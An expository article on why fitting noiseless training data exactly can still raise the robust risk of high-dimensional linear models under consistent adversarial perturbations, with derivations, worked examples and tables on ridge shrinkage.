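# Why interpolation can harm robustness in high-dimensional linear models even when the labels carry no noise

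## Background: exact fits, ridge penalties and the case with no noise

A model interpolates its training data when it reproduces every training label exactly. In classical statistics, such a fit is a warning sign, because real labels contain errors and reproducing them distorts the model's predictions. But large neural networks often fit their training sets exactly and still predict well on new data, and theorists later found similar behaviour in linear regression with more parameters than samples.

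A robust model must also keep its error low when an attacker, or a modest change in conditions, shifts each test input slightly. Label noise is the usual reason for avoiding an exact fit, but Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) proved in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that an exact fit can damage the robustness of linear models even if every training label is correct.

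### The linear model and its exact fits

Each input x is a vector of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution. Its target is y = ⟨θ*, x⟩, the inner product of x with an unknown vector θ* of length 1. A learner forms an estimate θ̂ of θ* from n inputs and their labels. In general, each training label is the target plus a random error of variance σ², and in the noiseless case σ² = 0.

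Each training example gives one linear equation, ⟨θ, xᵢ⟩ = yᵢ, that an exact fit must satisfy. If d exceeds n, there are fewer equations than unknowns. The true vector θ* solves all of them, and so does θ* plus any vector orthogonal to all n training inputs. Those orthogonal vectors form a space of dimension d − n, so there are infinitely many exact fits, called interpolators. They all have zero training loss, so the loss gives no reason to prefer one to another.

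The minimum-norm interpolator is the vector with the smallest Euclidean length among those that fit the training data exactly. In a small example, d = 2, n = 1, θ* = (1, 0), and the single training input (1, 1) has label 1. Every vector (a, 1 − a) fits this label, and the shortest is (½, ½). Its first coordinate is half the true value, and its second is ½ when the true value is 0.

This solution attracts interest largely because gradient descent finds it without an explicit penalty on the vector's length. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. When gradient descent starts from zero, each step adds a linear combination of the training inputs, so the estimate stays in the n-dimensional space those inputs span. Only one exact fit lies in that space, and it is the shortest one. When the labels have no noise,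 it is also the projection of θ* onto that space.

Ridge regression gives up the exact fit in return for a shorter vector. The ridge estimator θ̂_λ minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ⟨θ, xᵢ⟩)² + λ‖θ‖²

for a penalty λ > 0. In the two-dimensional case it equals (1, 1)/(2 + λ). At λ = 1 that is (⅓, ⅓), which predicts ⅔ for a training label of 1, and as λ falls to 0 the estimate returns to (½, ½). The same limit holds in general. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, derive it from the singular value decomposition, which splits the training inputs into perpendicular directions, each with a strength s. In the scaling used here and with noiseless labels, the penalty multiplies the minimum-norm interpolator's component along each direction by s²/(s² + nλ). The factor is below 1 for every positive λ and tends to 1 as λ vanishes.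 The minimum-norm interpolator is therefore the end point of the ridge path, and to ask whether interpolation hurts is, within this family, to ask whether the best λ is zero or positive.

Which estimate is "best" depends on how we measure error. The standard risk is the expected squared difference between ⟨θ̂, x⟩ and ⟨θ*, x⟩ on a fresh, unperturbed input. For the Gaussian inputs above, it equals ‖θ̂ − θ*‖², the squared distance between the estimate and the truth. The estimate θ̂ = 0, which does not depend on the data, has standard risk 1.

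### The proportional regime

In textbook asymptotics, d stays fixed while n grows. The estimate then converges to θ*, so the analysis can't show the effects of having too many parameters. In the proportional regime, d and n grow together with d/n fixed at γ, so a problem with γ = 8 has eight parameters per sample at every size.

This limit yields exact values for the risk, not just bounds. The risk depends on the random training inputs only through the eigenvalues of their sample covariance matrix and the position of θ* relative to its eigenvectors. Gaussian inputs of this kind have no preferred direction, so the position of θ* averages out. As the matrix grows, the distribution of its eigenvalues converges to the Marchenko–Pastur law, whose shape depends only on γ. We can therefore compute the limiting risk from γ, λ and σ².

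Hastie and colleagues calculate the standard risk of the minimum-norm interpolator. Without noise, the interpolator's error is the part of θ* outside the span of the training inputs. That span is a random n-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, so by symmetry it captures on average a share n/d of the squared length of θ*. The standard risk therefore converges to 1 − 1/γ. Noisy labels add σ²/(γ − 1) to this limit.

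These limits are accurate at moderate sizes. Hastie and colleagues compared their risk curves with simulations at n = 200 and bounded the gap from the limits at finite n and d. Donhauser and colleagues used n = 1,000 and found close agreement for the robust risk as well.

### Why regularization came to look redundant

The older view was that a linear model that fits high-dimensional data perfectly "will perform extremely poorly on an independent test set", in the words of a popular 2013 textbook quoted by Kobak and colleagues. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin and colleagues instead proposed the double descent curve. As a model gains capacity, its test error first falls and then rises, as in the textbooks, until the model has just enough capacity to fit the training data perfectly. Beyond that point the error falls again.

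Linear regression shows where the second descent comes from. For fixed training inputs, the standard risk is the sum of a bias and a variance. The bias is the error that would remain if one averaged the estimate over many draws of the label noise, and the variance is the scatter around that average. The table gives values from the formulas of Hastie and colleagues at σ² = 0.2.

| γ | Bias | Variance | Standard risk, minimum-norm interpolator | Standard risk, best ridge penalty |
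|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Near γ = 1 the variance is enormous, and a ridge penalty removes most of it. By γ = 10 there is almost no variance even without a penalty, because the extra parameters act like one. With more columns to spread the fit over, the shortest exact solution gets shorter, and the noise changes it less.

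In this model, the best penalty for standard risk is λ = σ²γ. It is zero when there is no noise and positive otherwise, even where the gain from using it is too small to matter.

Other data favour interpolation more strongly. Kobak and colleagues predicted ten clinical measurements in 64 rats from the expression levels of 3,116 genes. The smallest penalty they tried gave the lowest cross-validated error for five of the measurements and close to the lowest for four more. They then simulated 1,000 correlated predictors with θ* pointing along the direction of greatest variance, and the best penalty was λ = −150. They argue that the many low-variance directions already act as a ridge penalty, which can be too strong, and that a negative λ partly cancels it.

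Wu and Xu's *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) works out when this happens in the proportional regime. With more parameters than samples, the best penalty is negative if the signal is strong relative to the noise and is concentrated in the high-variance directions of the input, which includes noiseless cases. The best penalty is never negative if the inputs vary equally in all directions, as they do in the model above. *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition* (2020) also gives a case where interpolation is optimal even though the labels are noisy.

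By 2021 these results had led to what Donhauser and colleagues call a narrative: with enough parameters, an explicit penalty is redundant or even harmful. This is a fair summary of work from about 2019 to 2021, with the caveat that the work measured standard risk. Research on the sign of the best penalty has since moved to test data that differ from the training data, for instance in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024).

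### Robust overfitting and the explanation by noise

The first evidence against the narrative came from deep networks. Adversarial training is a defence in which, at each step, an attack searches for the small change to each training image that raises the loss most, and the network updates on the changed images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tracked the error of networks trained this way on attacked test images throughout training.

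On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value, robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even as the robust loss on the training set kept falling. This pattern, named robust overfitting in the paper, appeared on every dataset tested. Under the same size of attack, error rose from 39.0% to 45.6% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Stopping training early avoided most of the increase in error.

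Double descent does not explain why longer training makes robust error worse. When Rice and colleagues varied the width of their networks, robust error followed the double descent curve and was still improving for the largest networks, but longer training made it worse at every width. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that this effect is much weaker on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of size 2/255 than with 8/255.

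The most common explanation for why interpolation harms robustness is label noise. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved a version that applies to any classifier. Suppose that a moderate number of small balls covers much of the data, that each ball lies inside one class and holds a non-negligible share of the probability, and that noise flips each training label with some small probability. Once the sample is large enough for each ball to contain a flipped label, a classifier that fits all the labels makes a mistake somewhere in every ball. An attacker can then get any test point in these balls misclassified by moving it no further than the width of a ball. Standard test error can still be low, since the mistakes may occupy almost no volume.

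Sanyal and colleagues also found wrong labels in MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and observed that adversarially trained networks did not fit some of them. They cautioned, however, that removing the noisy labels does not by itself produce a robust classifier.

Later work extended the explanation. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens the theorem. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes adversarial risk to fitting noise, even when the true function is robust. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) finds label noise even with clean datasets, because an attacked image keeps its original label although its true label distribution has changed.

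*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends the meaning of "noise" furthest. In one experiment, it shuffled the labels of only those training images that the network could not learn robustly. Robust test accuracy deteriorated just as it had with the correct labels. If this holds generally, a correctly labelled example can harm robustness as label noise does, and "noise" no longer means error in the labels. The question is still open for deep networks; *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists competing explanations based on stability, training dynamics and the complexity of representations.

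### What is left to explain without noise

Donhauser and colleagues first tried to remove noise from real images. They took the digits 1 and 3 from MNIST, trained networks of three widths, and discarded every image that any of the three took more than 100 passes through the data to fit. Networks trained on 2,000 of the remaining images still had lower robust accuracy at the end of training than at their best point. This suggests that robust accuracy can fall even without noise, but nobody can certify that a set of real images is noise-free. A linear model avoids this problem because its noise variance σ² can be set to 0.

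Without label noise, the usual argument for a penalty, that it reduces variance, no longer applies. Given the training inputs, nothing in the estimate is random, so its variance is zero. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) distinguishes this variance, over the label noise alone, from variance that also includes the draw of the inputs. Under the wider definition the minimum-norm interpolator does have variance, because a different sample spans a different subspace. A short calculation gives (1/γ)(1 − 1/γ), which at γ = 8 is about 0.11 out of a total standard risk of 0.875. Even under this definition the usual argument fails, because the best penalty for standard risk is still zero.

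Bias also seems to be a reason to expect any ridge penalty λ > 0 to reduce robustness, but Donhauser and colleagues refute this argument. It starts from a result of Hastie and colleagues, who show that without noise the squared length of the minimum-norm interpolator tends to 1/γ, while that of the true vector is 1. The interpolator is therefore already too short, and a ridge penalty strengthens the preference for short vectors. If that preference is the likely cause of the interpolator's poor performance under perturbation, a penalty should make the performance worse.

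Their theorem gives the exact limiting robust risk of the ridge estimator. This risk is the estimator's expected squared error when each test input undergoes the worst small change that leaves its true target unchanged. With noiseless labels, it is lowest at a strictly positive λ. They also derived corresponding limits for classification. In those limits, a penalized classifier again has lower robust risk than the robust max-margin interpolator, which is the classifier that separates the perturbed training points by the widest margin.

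## What a consistent perturbation measures

If an attacker alters a photograph of a panda too slightly for anyone to notice, the photograph still shows a panda, so a neural network that then puts it in another class is wrong. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) use this example in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* to introduce consistent perturbations, which leave the true answer unchanged. An attacker allowed to make larger changes could repaint the panda to look like another animal, and a network that changed its answer would then be right. Donhauser and colleagues call a perturbation inconsistent if only its size is restricted, so that it may change the true answer.

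### From images to a linear model

The definition of a consistent perturbation used in the linear theory comes from *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020). A perturbation is consistent if the target has the same distribution given the perturbed input as given the original. Examples in the paper include small rotations, horizontal flips and brightness changes for images, and replacing a word with a synonym for text.

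In a noiseless linear model the target is ⟨θ*, x⟩, so adding δ to x leaves the target unchanged exactly when ⟨θ*, δ⟩ = 0. A consistent perturbation is therefore orthogonal to θ*. If θ* = (1, 0, …, 0), the target is the first coordinate of the input, and an attacker may change every other coordinate. Donhauser and colleagues adopted this orthogonality condition and added a size limit, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Adversarial training often raises a network's error on ordinary images, and work by Raghunathan and colleagues suggests that this comes from a shortage of data. On CIFAR-10, they found that the gap in standard error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew. Earlier theories assumed either that no classifier is both accurate and robust, or that the family of models under study is too small to contain one. In either case, the gap would persist with unlimited data. Raghunathan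 and colleagues objected that people classify imperceptibly altered images correctly, so an accurate and robust classifier exists, and that deep networks are flexible enough to fit even random labels.

They then reproduced the conflict in a linear model where θ* has no error of either kind. In a three-dimensional example, let θ* = (1, 0, 1), ignoring the convention that θ* has length 1 to keep the numbers round, and let the only training input be (0, 0, 1), with label 1. The shortest exact fit is (0, 0, 1), which misses the first coordinate of θ* and gets the other two right. Now suppose we add the input (1, 1, 0), which is a consistent perturbation of the original input because its true target is also 1, and we label it exactly. The shortest vector that fits both points is (½, ½, 1), which recovers half of the missing first coordinate but gets the second wrong by ½.

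Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction. If the first two coordinates have variances v₁ and v₂, the standard error changes from v₁ to (v₁ + v₂)/4, so it increases whenever v₂ > 3v₁. At v₂ = 9v₁, adding the correctly labelled point makes the standard error two and a half times as large.

Their general theorem splits the part of θ* that the original data miss into a vector v, which the extra data reveal, and a vector w, which remains missing. Adding the extra data lowers the standard error by vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The first term is never negative, but the second can be, and the error rises if the second is negative enough to outweigh the first. When Σ is the identity matrix, the second term is zero because v and w are orthogonal, so consistent extra data never increase the standard error.

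The inputs in the model of Donhauser and colleagues have exactly this covariance, so their result needs a different explanation. They also compare an interpolator with a ridge estimator that fits no label exactly, whereas Raghunathan and colleagues compare two interpolators, one of which fits more points.

Raghunathan and colleagues also proposed a remedy that uses unlabelled inputs to keep the robust fit's predictions close to those of the ordinary fit. They proved that, in noiseless linear regression with a known input covariance, the resulting estimator has no higher standard error than the ordinary fit, and its robust error equals its standard error. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 additional unlabelled images, a version of the method raised adversarial training's robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5% and its standard accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%.

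### The robust risk in closed form

For regression with Gaussian inputs, two numbers determine the robust risk at any ε. One is the standard risk, R = ‖θ̂ − θ*‖². The other is P, the squared length of the orthogonal component θ̂⊥, the part of θ̂ perpendicular to θ*. Donhauser and colleagues derive the formula in a few lines. On a perturbed input, the prediction error is

⟨θ̂, x + δ⟩ − ⟨θ*, x⟩ = ⟨θ̂ − θ*, x⟩ + ⟨θ̂, δ⟩.

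Write e for ⟨θ̂ − θ*, x⟩, the error before the attack. Because δ is orthogonal to θ*, the part of θ̂ that points along θ* adds nothing to the last term, which reduces to ⟨θ̂⊥, δ⟩. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this lies between −ε√P and ε√P. The attacker can reach either end by moving x a distance ε along θ̂⊥ or directly against it, and does the most damage by choosing the end with the same sign as e. The worst squared error is then

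(|e| + ε√P)² = e² + 2ε√P·|e| + ε²P.

It remains to average over x. The coordinates of x are independent standard normal variables, so e is normal with mean 0 and variance R. The average of e² is R. The average of |e| is √(2/π)·√R, since a standard normal variable has mean absolute value √(2/π), about 0.80. Putting these in gives

robust risk = R + ε²P + √(8/π)·ε·√(PR).

In the earlier two-dimensional example, θ* = (1, 0) and the minimum-norm interpolator is (½, ½), so R = ½ and P = ¼. At ε = 0.4, the value Donhauser and colleagues use in their regression experiments, the term ε²P adds 0.04 and the cross term adds 0.23, raising the risk from 0.50 to 0.77. The cross term is larger because it is proportional to ε rather than ε². It exists only because the attacker sees each input and can push the prediction further in the direction of its existing error.

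The input, a vector of d standard normal coordinates, has length close to √d, or about 89 when d = 8,000, so a perturbation of length ε = 0.4 is less than half a percent as long. A consistent perturbation of the same length in a random direction would typically change the prediction by about 1/89 as much as the worst one. The robust risk therefore measures sensitivity to the worst direction, and it can be high even when random perturbations of the same size barely change the model's predictions.

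R includes P, since Pythagoras' theorem gives R = (1 − a)² + P, where a = ⟨θ̂, θ*⟩ is the alignment. An error along θ* therefore counts once, through R, while an error perpendicular to θ* counts in R and again in both terms that involve ε. When P = 0, θ̂ is a multiple of θ*, possibly zero, and its robust risk equals its standard risk at every ε. The robust risk of θ* itself is zero, so any robust risk of an estimate comes from estimation error. With noiseless labels and at least as many samples as parameters, the training equations determine θ* exactly and the robust risk is zero.

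### If the attacker may change the target

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, had already derived the formula for inconsistent perturbations. The argument is the same, except that the attacker can now exploit the whole of θ̂, so its full length replaces that of the orthogonal component. Without label noise the risk is

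R + ε²‖θ̂‖² + √(8/π)·ε·‖θ̂‖·√R.

Under this measure even θ* has a risk of ε², or 0.16 at ε = 0.4. More data cannot remove this risk, because the attacker moves the true target by up to ε and the measure still compares the prediction with the original target.

A positive risk for θ* makes accuracy and robustness conflict with infinite data only if some other vector has a lower risk. Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, work out when such a vector exists for Euclidean perturbations. With the Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels used here, θ* minimizes both the standard risk and the inconsistent robust risk as long as ε is at most √(2/π), about 0.80. Shortening θ* by a small amount t reduces the second term of the robust risk by about 2ε²t but adds a cross term of about √(8/π)·εt, so it lowers the robust risk only when ε exceeds √(2/π). At ε = 1, the vector ½θ* has a robust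 risk of 0.90, compared with 1 for θ*. When ε exceeds √(π/2), about 1.25, predicting zero for every input minimizes the robust risk.

Label noise removes the threshold. Javanmard and colleagues measure error against noisy labels and show that the vectors with the best trade-offs between the two risks are shortened copies of θ* for any positive ε. With noise, the typical absolute error is already positive at θ*. Shortening θ* by a small amount t therefore reduces both terms that contain ε in proportion to t, while the standard risk rises only in proportion to t². Their calculation uses the true distribution rather than a finite sample, so the conflict between the two risks persists with infinite data.

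A companion paper, also called *Robust Linear Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2023), extends the analysis to other ways of measuring a perturbation and to inputs with any covariance. For each attack size, it identifies a level of standard risk at which a model can already be about as robust as any linear model can be. Reducing standard risk below that level may make the model less robust. The results hold up to constant factors, so they show where accuracy and robustness can seriously conflict but don't give an exact threshold such as 0.80.

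So at ε = 0.4, θ* would be the ideal estimate under either kind of perturbation, but the choice between them still matters for judging a ridge penalty. A penalty shortens θ̂, and the inconsistent risk depends on the whole length of θ̂, including the part along θ*. A penalized estimate could therefore lower its inconsistent risk just by responding less to the true signal. Under consistent perturbations, shrinking the part along θ* only raises the risk (as long as a is at most 1), so a penalty can help only by reducing the orthogonal component.

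Inconsistent perturbations can also add label noise to a noiseless training set. In their classification experiments, Donhauser and colleagues set θ* = (1, 0, …, 0), so the label is the sign of the first coordinate. They let the attacker change every coordinate by up to ε = 0.1. The first coordinate lies within 0.1 of zero for about 8% of inputs, and for these the attacker can change the correct label. When that happens, training on the perturbed input with its old label adds noise, as it does with attacked images.

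### Shifts in the mean of the test inputs

The robust risk also matters outside security. For example, a new measuring instrument might add the same offset to every input. Donhauser and colleagues show that the robust risk is an upper bound on the error after any such shift that is orthogonal to θ* and no longer than ε.

In a mean shift, the same δ applies to every test input, so the worst case is the largest average error over all allowed values of δ. An attacker can choose a different δ for each input, so the robust risk is the average of each input's largest error. An average of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages, so the robust risk is at least as large as the worst case under a mean shift.

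For squared error, we can calculate the worst shift exactly. With δ fixed, the error is e + ⟨θ̂⊥, δ⟩. Since e averages to zero, so does the cross term in the squared error, and the largest risk is therefore R + ε²P. For the interpolator (½, ½) at ε = 0.4, this is 0.54, well below the robust risk of 0.77.

The bound is therefore loose at small ε. A low robust risk guarantees a low error under these shifts, but an estimate with a lower robust risk than another does not necessarily have a lower error under a shift. The orthogonal component still plays the same role here, since the shift acts only through that part of the estimate.

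### Which inputs of a classifier are open to attack

For a linear classifier the label is the sign of the score ⟨θ*, x⟩, and the model predicts the sign of ⟨θ̂, x⟩. An attack succeeds when it reverses the model's prediction, and it must move the model's score by at least |⟨θ̂, x⟩| to do so. A consistent perturbation can move that score by at most ε√P. Vilucchio and colleagues conclude that a consistent attack on the input x exists if and only if

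ε√P ≥ |⟨θ̂, x⟩|.

This is the Euclidean case of their result. For other size limits, such as a cap on the change in each coordinate, √P is replaced by the distance from θ̂⊥ to the line through θ* in the dual norm (the sum of absolute values for a cap on each coordinate).

The inputs that satisfy the condition form a slab around the model's decision boundary. Its half-width is ρε, where ρ = √P/‖θ̂‖ is the sine of the angle between θ̂ and θ*. If the attacker may also change the true score, the condition becomes ε‖θ̂‖ ≥ |⟨θ̂, x⟩|, and the slab widens to include every input within a distance ε of the boundary. When θ̂ is perfectly aligned with θ*, ρ is zero and the slab for consistent attacks has zero width.

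To measure the damage, Vilucchio and colleagues define three error rates:

- The robust error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong under the worst perturbation of size at most ε, consistent or not.
- The consistent robust error is the same share when the attacker may use only perturbations that keep the true score fixed.
- The consistent boundary error counts only those inputs that the model classified correctly before the consistent attack.

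For Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels, the consistent robust error at size ε equals the ordinary robust error at the reduced size ρε. The unrestricted attacker subtracts a fixed amount, ε‖θ̂‖, from the margin by which the model is right. The consistent attacker subtracts ε√P, which is ρ times as much. Vilucchio and colleagues also prove that the consistent robust error is at least ρ times the ordinary robust error at the same ε. When θ̂ is nearly perpendicular to θ*, ρ is close to 1 and requiring consistency hardly restricts the attacker.

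The vector (½, ½) makes an angle of 45° with θ* = (1, 0), so ρ is about 0.71. As a classifier, it misclassifies 25% of standard normal inputs without any attack. At ε = 0.4, the consistent robust error is 37% and the ordinary robust error is 43%. The consistent boundary error is the difference between 37% and 25%, which is 12 percentage points. Consistent attacks exist for 22% of all inputs, but the model already misclassifies almost half of these, and reversing its prediction on them would correct the mistake.

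These percentages do not depend on the dimension as long as ε and the angle stay fixed. If ε instead grows in proportion to the typical input length, then in high dimensions a consistent Euclidean attack can succeed on nearly every input unless the classifier is perfectly aligned. Vulnerability also depends on the covariance of the inputs. Vilucchio and colleagues compared classifiers with the same alignment and P, and found more vulnerability when the orthogonal component lay in directions where the inputs vary little. Such a component adds little to the spread of the model's scores, so more inputs score close to zero, but an attacker can exploit it just as easily.

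In noiseless regression, enough data eliminate the vulnerability to consistent attacks, but in classification more data only reduce it, because a label gives the sign of ⟨θ*, x⟩ instead of its exact value. For the continuous distributions of θ* that Vilucchio and colleagues consider, even the best possible estimator's error falls only in proportion to d/n, so some vulnerability remains at every finite ratio of samples to parameters.

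In classification, the consistency condition is stricter than preserving the correct label requires. The condition keeps the true score fixed, and in regression that score is the target. A classifier's target is only the sign of the score, which many perturbations leave unchanged even though they change the score. At ε = 0.4, with θ* of length 1, about 69% of standard normal inputs have a true score larger than 0.4 in absolute value. No perturbation of length at most ε can change the correct label of these inputs, yet the condition still excludes every perturbation that is not orthogonal to θ*.

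Keeping the score fixed is stricter than keeping the label fixed. Vilucchio and colleagues point out that this makes their consistent error rates lower bounds on the error from label-preserving attacks, while the ordinary robust error is an upper bound. In the 45° example, an attacker who must preserve only the label would cause an error between 37% and 43%.

Their condition also suggests protecting a classifier by bringing θ̂ closer to the direction of θ* or by reducing its orthogonal component. They consider alignment mostly outside the statistician's control and recommend regularization to reduce the orthogonal component. Multiplying θ̂ by a constant doesn't make a classifier more robust, because both sides of the condition change by the same factor. In regression it changes the robust risk, since a shorter estimate has a smaller orthogonal component but may also lose alignment.

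## Why shrinking the interpolator helps when the labels are exact

A penalty can lower the robust risk only by shortening the orthogonal component of the estimate, but it also raises the standard risk by moving the estimate away from the minimum-norm interpolator. In regression with noiseless labels, Pythagoras' theorem is almost enough to show why shortening that component is worth the increase in standard risk.

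### The interpolator as a projection

Let θ̂₀ be the minimum-norm interpolator. With exact labels it is the projection of θ* onto the span of the training inputs, so the part of θ* that it misses, θ* − θ̂₀, is perpendicular to every vector in the span, including θ̂₀ itself. The origin, θ̂₀ and θ* are therefore the corners of a right triangle. The right angle is at θ̂₀, and the hypotenuse is θ*, with length 1. Four quantities follow from this triangle:

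- The squared length of θ̂₀ is about 1/γ, the share of θ* that the span captures.
- The alignment ⟨θ̂₀, θ*⟩ is also about 1/γ. The missed part of θ* contributes nothing to this inner product, which leaves ⟨θ̂₀, θ̂₀⟩, the squared length.
- The standard risk is the squared length of the missed part, about 1 − 1/γ.
- The squared orthogonal component P is the squared length minus the squared alignment, 1/γ − 1/γ² = (γ − 1)/γ².

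The squared length averages 1/γ over training sets, and individual training sets stay close to that average. A lemma in *The hedgehog uniquely minimises every p-energy* (2026), a paper on an unrelated problem, shows that the squared length exactly follows a beta distribution with parameters n/2 and (d − n)/2. For n = 1,000 and d = 8,000, its mean is 0.125 and its standard deviation is about 0.005.

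At γ = 2 the squared length, the alignment and the standard risk are all ½, and P is ¼. The vector (½, ½) from the earlier two-dimensional example has the same values, so we can use it as a small model of the high-dimensional problem. At γ = 8, θ̂₀ has length 0.35 and an alignment of only 0.125. Its orthogonal component has length 0.33, so almost all of the vector is orthogonal to θ*.

### Too long, or pointing the wrong way?

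With exact labels, the interpolator is a projection of the true parameter vector, so it is never longer than that vector. A penalty therefore can't help by correcting excess length caused by overfitting.

Hastie and colleagues show that label noise adds σ²/(γ − 1) to the interpolator's squared length. At σ² = 0.2, the interpolator is longer than θ* when γ is below about 1.56, and at γ = 1.1 its squared length is 2.9. Theories that attribute poor robustness to noise often rely on this kind of growth. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* does, and it remarks that without noise the interpolator is a projection of the true vector and therefore "always robust". That is correct for the paper's question of whether the risk under attack can grow without limit as the sample grows, because a vector no longer than θ* cannot cause such growth. But a bounded risk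 can still be higher than necessary, so the relevant comparison here is with a shorter estimate.

Noise also accounts for the harm in a broader result by Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*. They give a lower bound on the worst-case robust risk of every interpolating method, for smooth functions instead of linear ones. The bound exceeds the best rate for unrestricted methods by a term made up of the label errors near each test point. This term is zero when every label is exact, so their result doesn't explain why interpolation can harm robustness without noise.

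Lengthening θ̂₀ does not improve it either, even though it is shorter than θ*. When γ = 8, we must stretch θ̂₀ by a factor of 8 to bring its alignment to 1, the alignment of θ* with itself. This multiplies P by 64, from 0.109 to 7, and raises the standard risk from 0.875 to 7.

The estimator's total length is a better guide to robustness when the attacker may also change the target. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) shows that the risk under unrestricted Euclidean attacks is within a constant factor of R + ε²‖θ̂‖², where R is the standard risk. For consistent perturbations, which leave the target unchanged, the part of the estimator orthogonal to θ* matters instead. This part makes up a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the interpolator's squared length, so its share grows with γ even as the vector gets shorter.

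### How exact labels produce an orthogonal component

An example in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) shows where the orthogonal component comes from. The training inputs are n equally spaced points on an interval, the features are d waves of increasing frequency, and the true function is the constant 1. Some of the faster waves equal 1 at every training point, so the training data can't distinguish them from the constant. Counting the constant itself, there are γ = d/n such features.

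Any coefficients on these features that add up to 1 fit the data exactly. Putting all the weight on the constant gives the true function, with a squared length of 1. Dividing the weight equally gives γ coefficients of 1/γ each, with a squared length of 1/γ. This is the smallest possible, so the equal division is the minimum-norm solution. Its coefficient on the constant is 1/γ, the same as the alignment in the Gaussian model, and its other γ − 1 coefficients have a total squared length of (γ − 1)/γ², the same as P in that model.

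The paper calls the surviving coefficient "survival" and the length of the spurious part "contamination". Equal division dilutes label noise, but it also dilutes the true signal and spreads it into features unrelated to the target.

The paper's account of ridge regression uses the same idea. A ridge estimate is the minimum-norm exact fit in a larger problem that has one artificial feature for each training example. These features can help fit the labels during training but are always zero on test inputs. In the two-dimensional example with λ = 1, the artificial feature equals 1 on the training input, like the two real ones. The minimum-norm exact fit is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and dropping the artificial coefficient leaves the ridge estimate, (⅓, ⅓).

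An attacker cannot exploit weight on a feature that is absent at test time. But the artificial feature also takes weight from the true one, and the alignment falls from ½ to ⅓. Whether the penalty is worthwhile depends on how the reduction in exploitable weight compares with the loss of alignment.

### A small retreat from the interpolator

Let v be any vector in the span of the training inputs. The step from v to θ̂₀ stays in the span, and the step from θ̂₀ to θ* is perpendicular to it, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

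‖v − θ*‖² = ‖v − θ̂₀‖² + ‖θ̂₀ − θ*‖².

The left side is the standard risk of v, and the last term is the standard risk of the interpolator. The interpolator therefore has the lowest standard risk in the span, and moving a distance h away from it adds exactly h². For example, moving 0.1 away adds 0.01, and moving 0.01 away adds 0.0001.

This step assumes that the inputs have equal variance in all directions. The standard risk is then an ordinary squared distance, and the minimum-norm rule minimizes ordinary length. Raghunathan and colleagues call this match the "right" inductive bias for standard error. If the variances are unequal, the risk and the norm no longer measure length in the same way, and the argument needs changing.

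Now shrink the interpolator to (1 − t)θ̂₀ for a small t. Its orthogonal component shrinks by the same factor, so P falls by about 2tP, while the standard risk rises by t²/γ. In the robust risk

R + ε²P + √(8/π)·ε·√(PR),

the second term therefore falls by about 2tε²P and the third by about t times its own size. Both reductions are proportional to t, and the increase in R is proportional to t². Halving t halves the benefit but quarters the cost. For any ε above 0 and any γ above 1, a sufficiently small retreat lowers the robust risk.

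Some shrinkage is always optimal in this model, but it barely helps when the perturbations are very small. For small ε, the best t is about √(2/π)·ε·(γ − 1)/√γ, and it lowers the robust risk by about (2/π)·ε²·(1 − 1/γ)². At γ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the best shrinkage shortens the interpolator by about 6% and lowers the robust risk from 0.559 to 0.557.

### The example at γ = 2

At ε = 0.4 the difference is easier to see. Multiply the interpolator by a factor s. For γ = 2 the alignment is s/2, the standard risk is 1 − s + s²/2, and the squared orthogonal component is s²/4. The robust risk formula then gives these values:

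| s | Alignment | Standard risk | Squared orthogonal component | Robust risk, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.766 |
| 0.9 | 0.450 | 0.505 | 0.203 | 0.742 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.531 | 0.141 | 0.728 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.063 | 0.761 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

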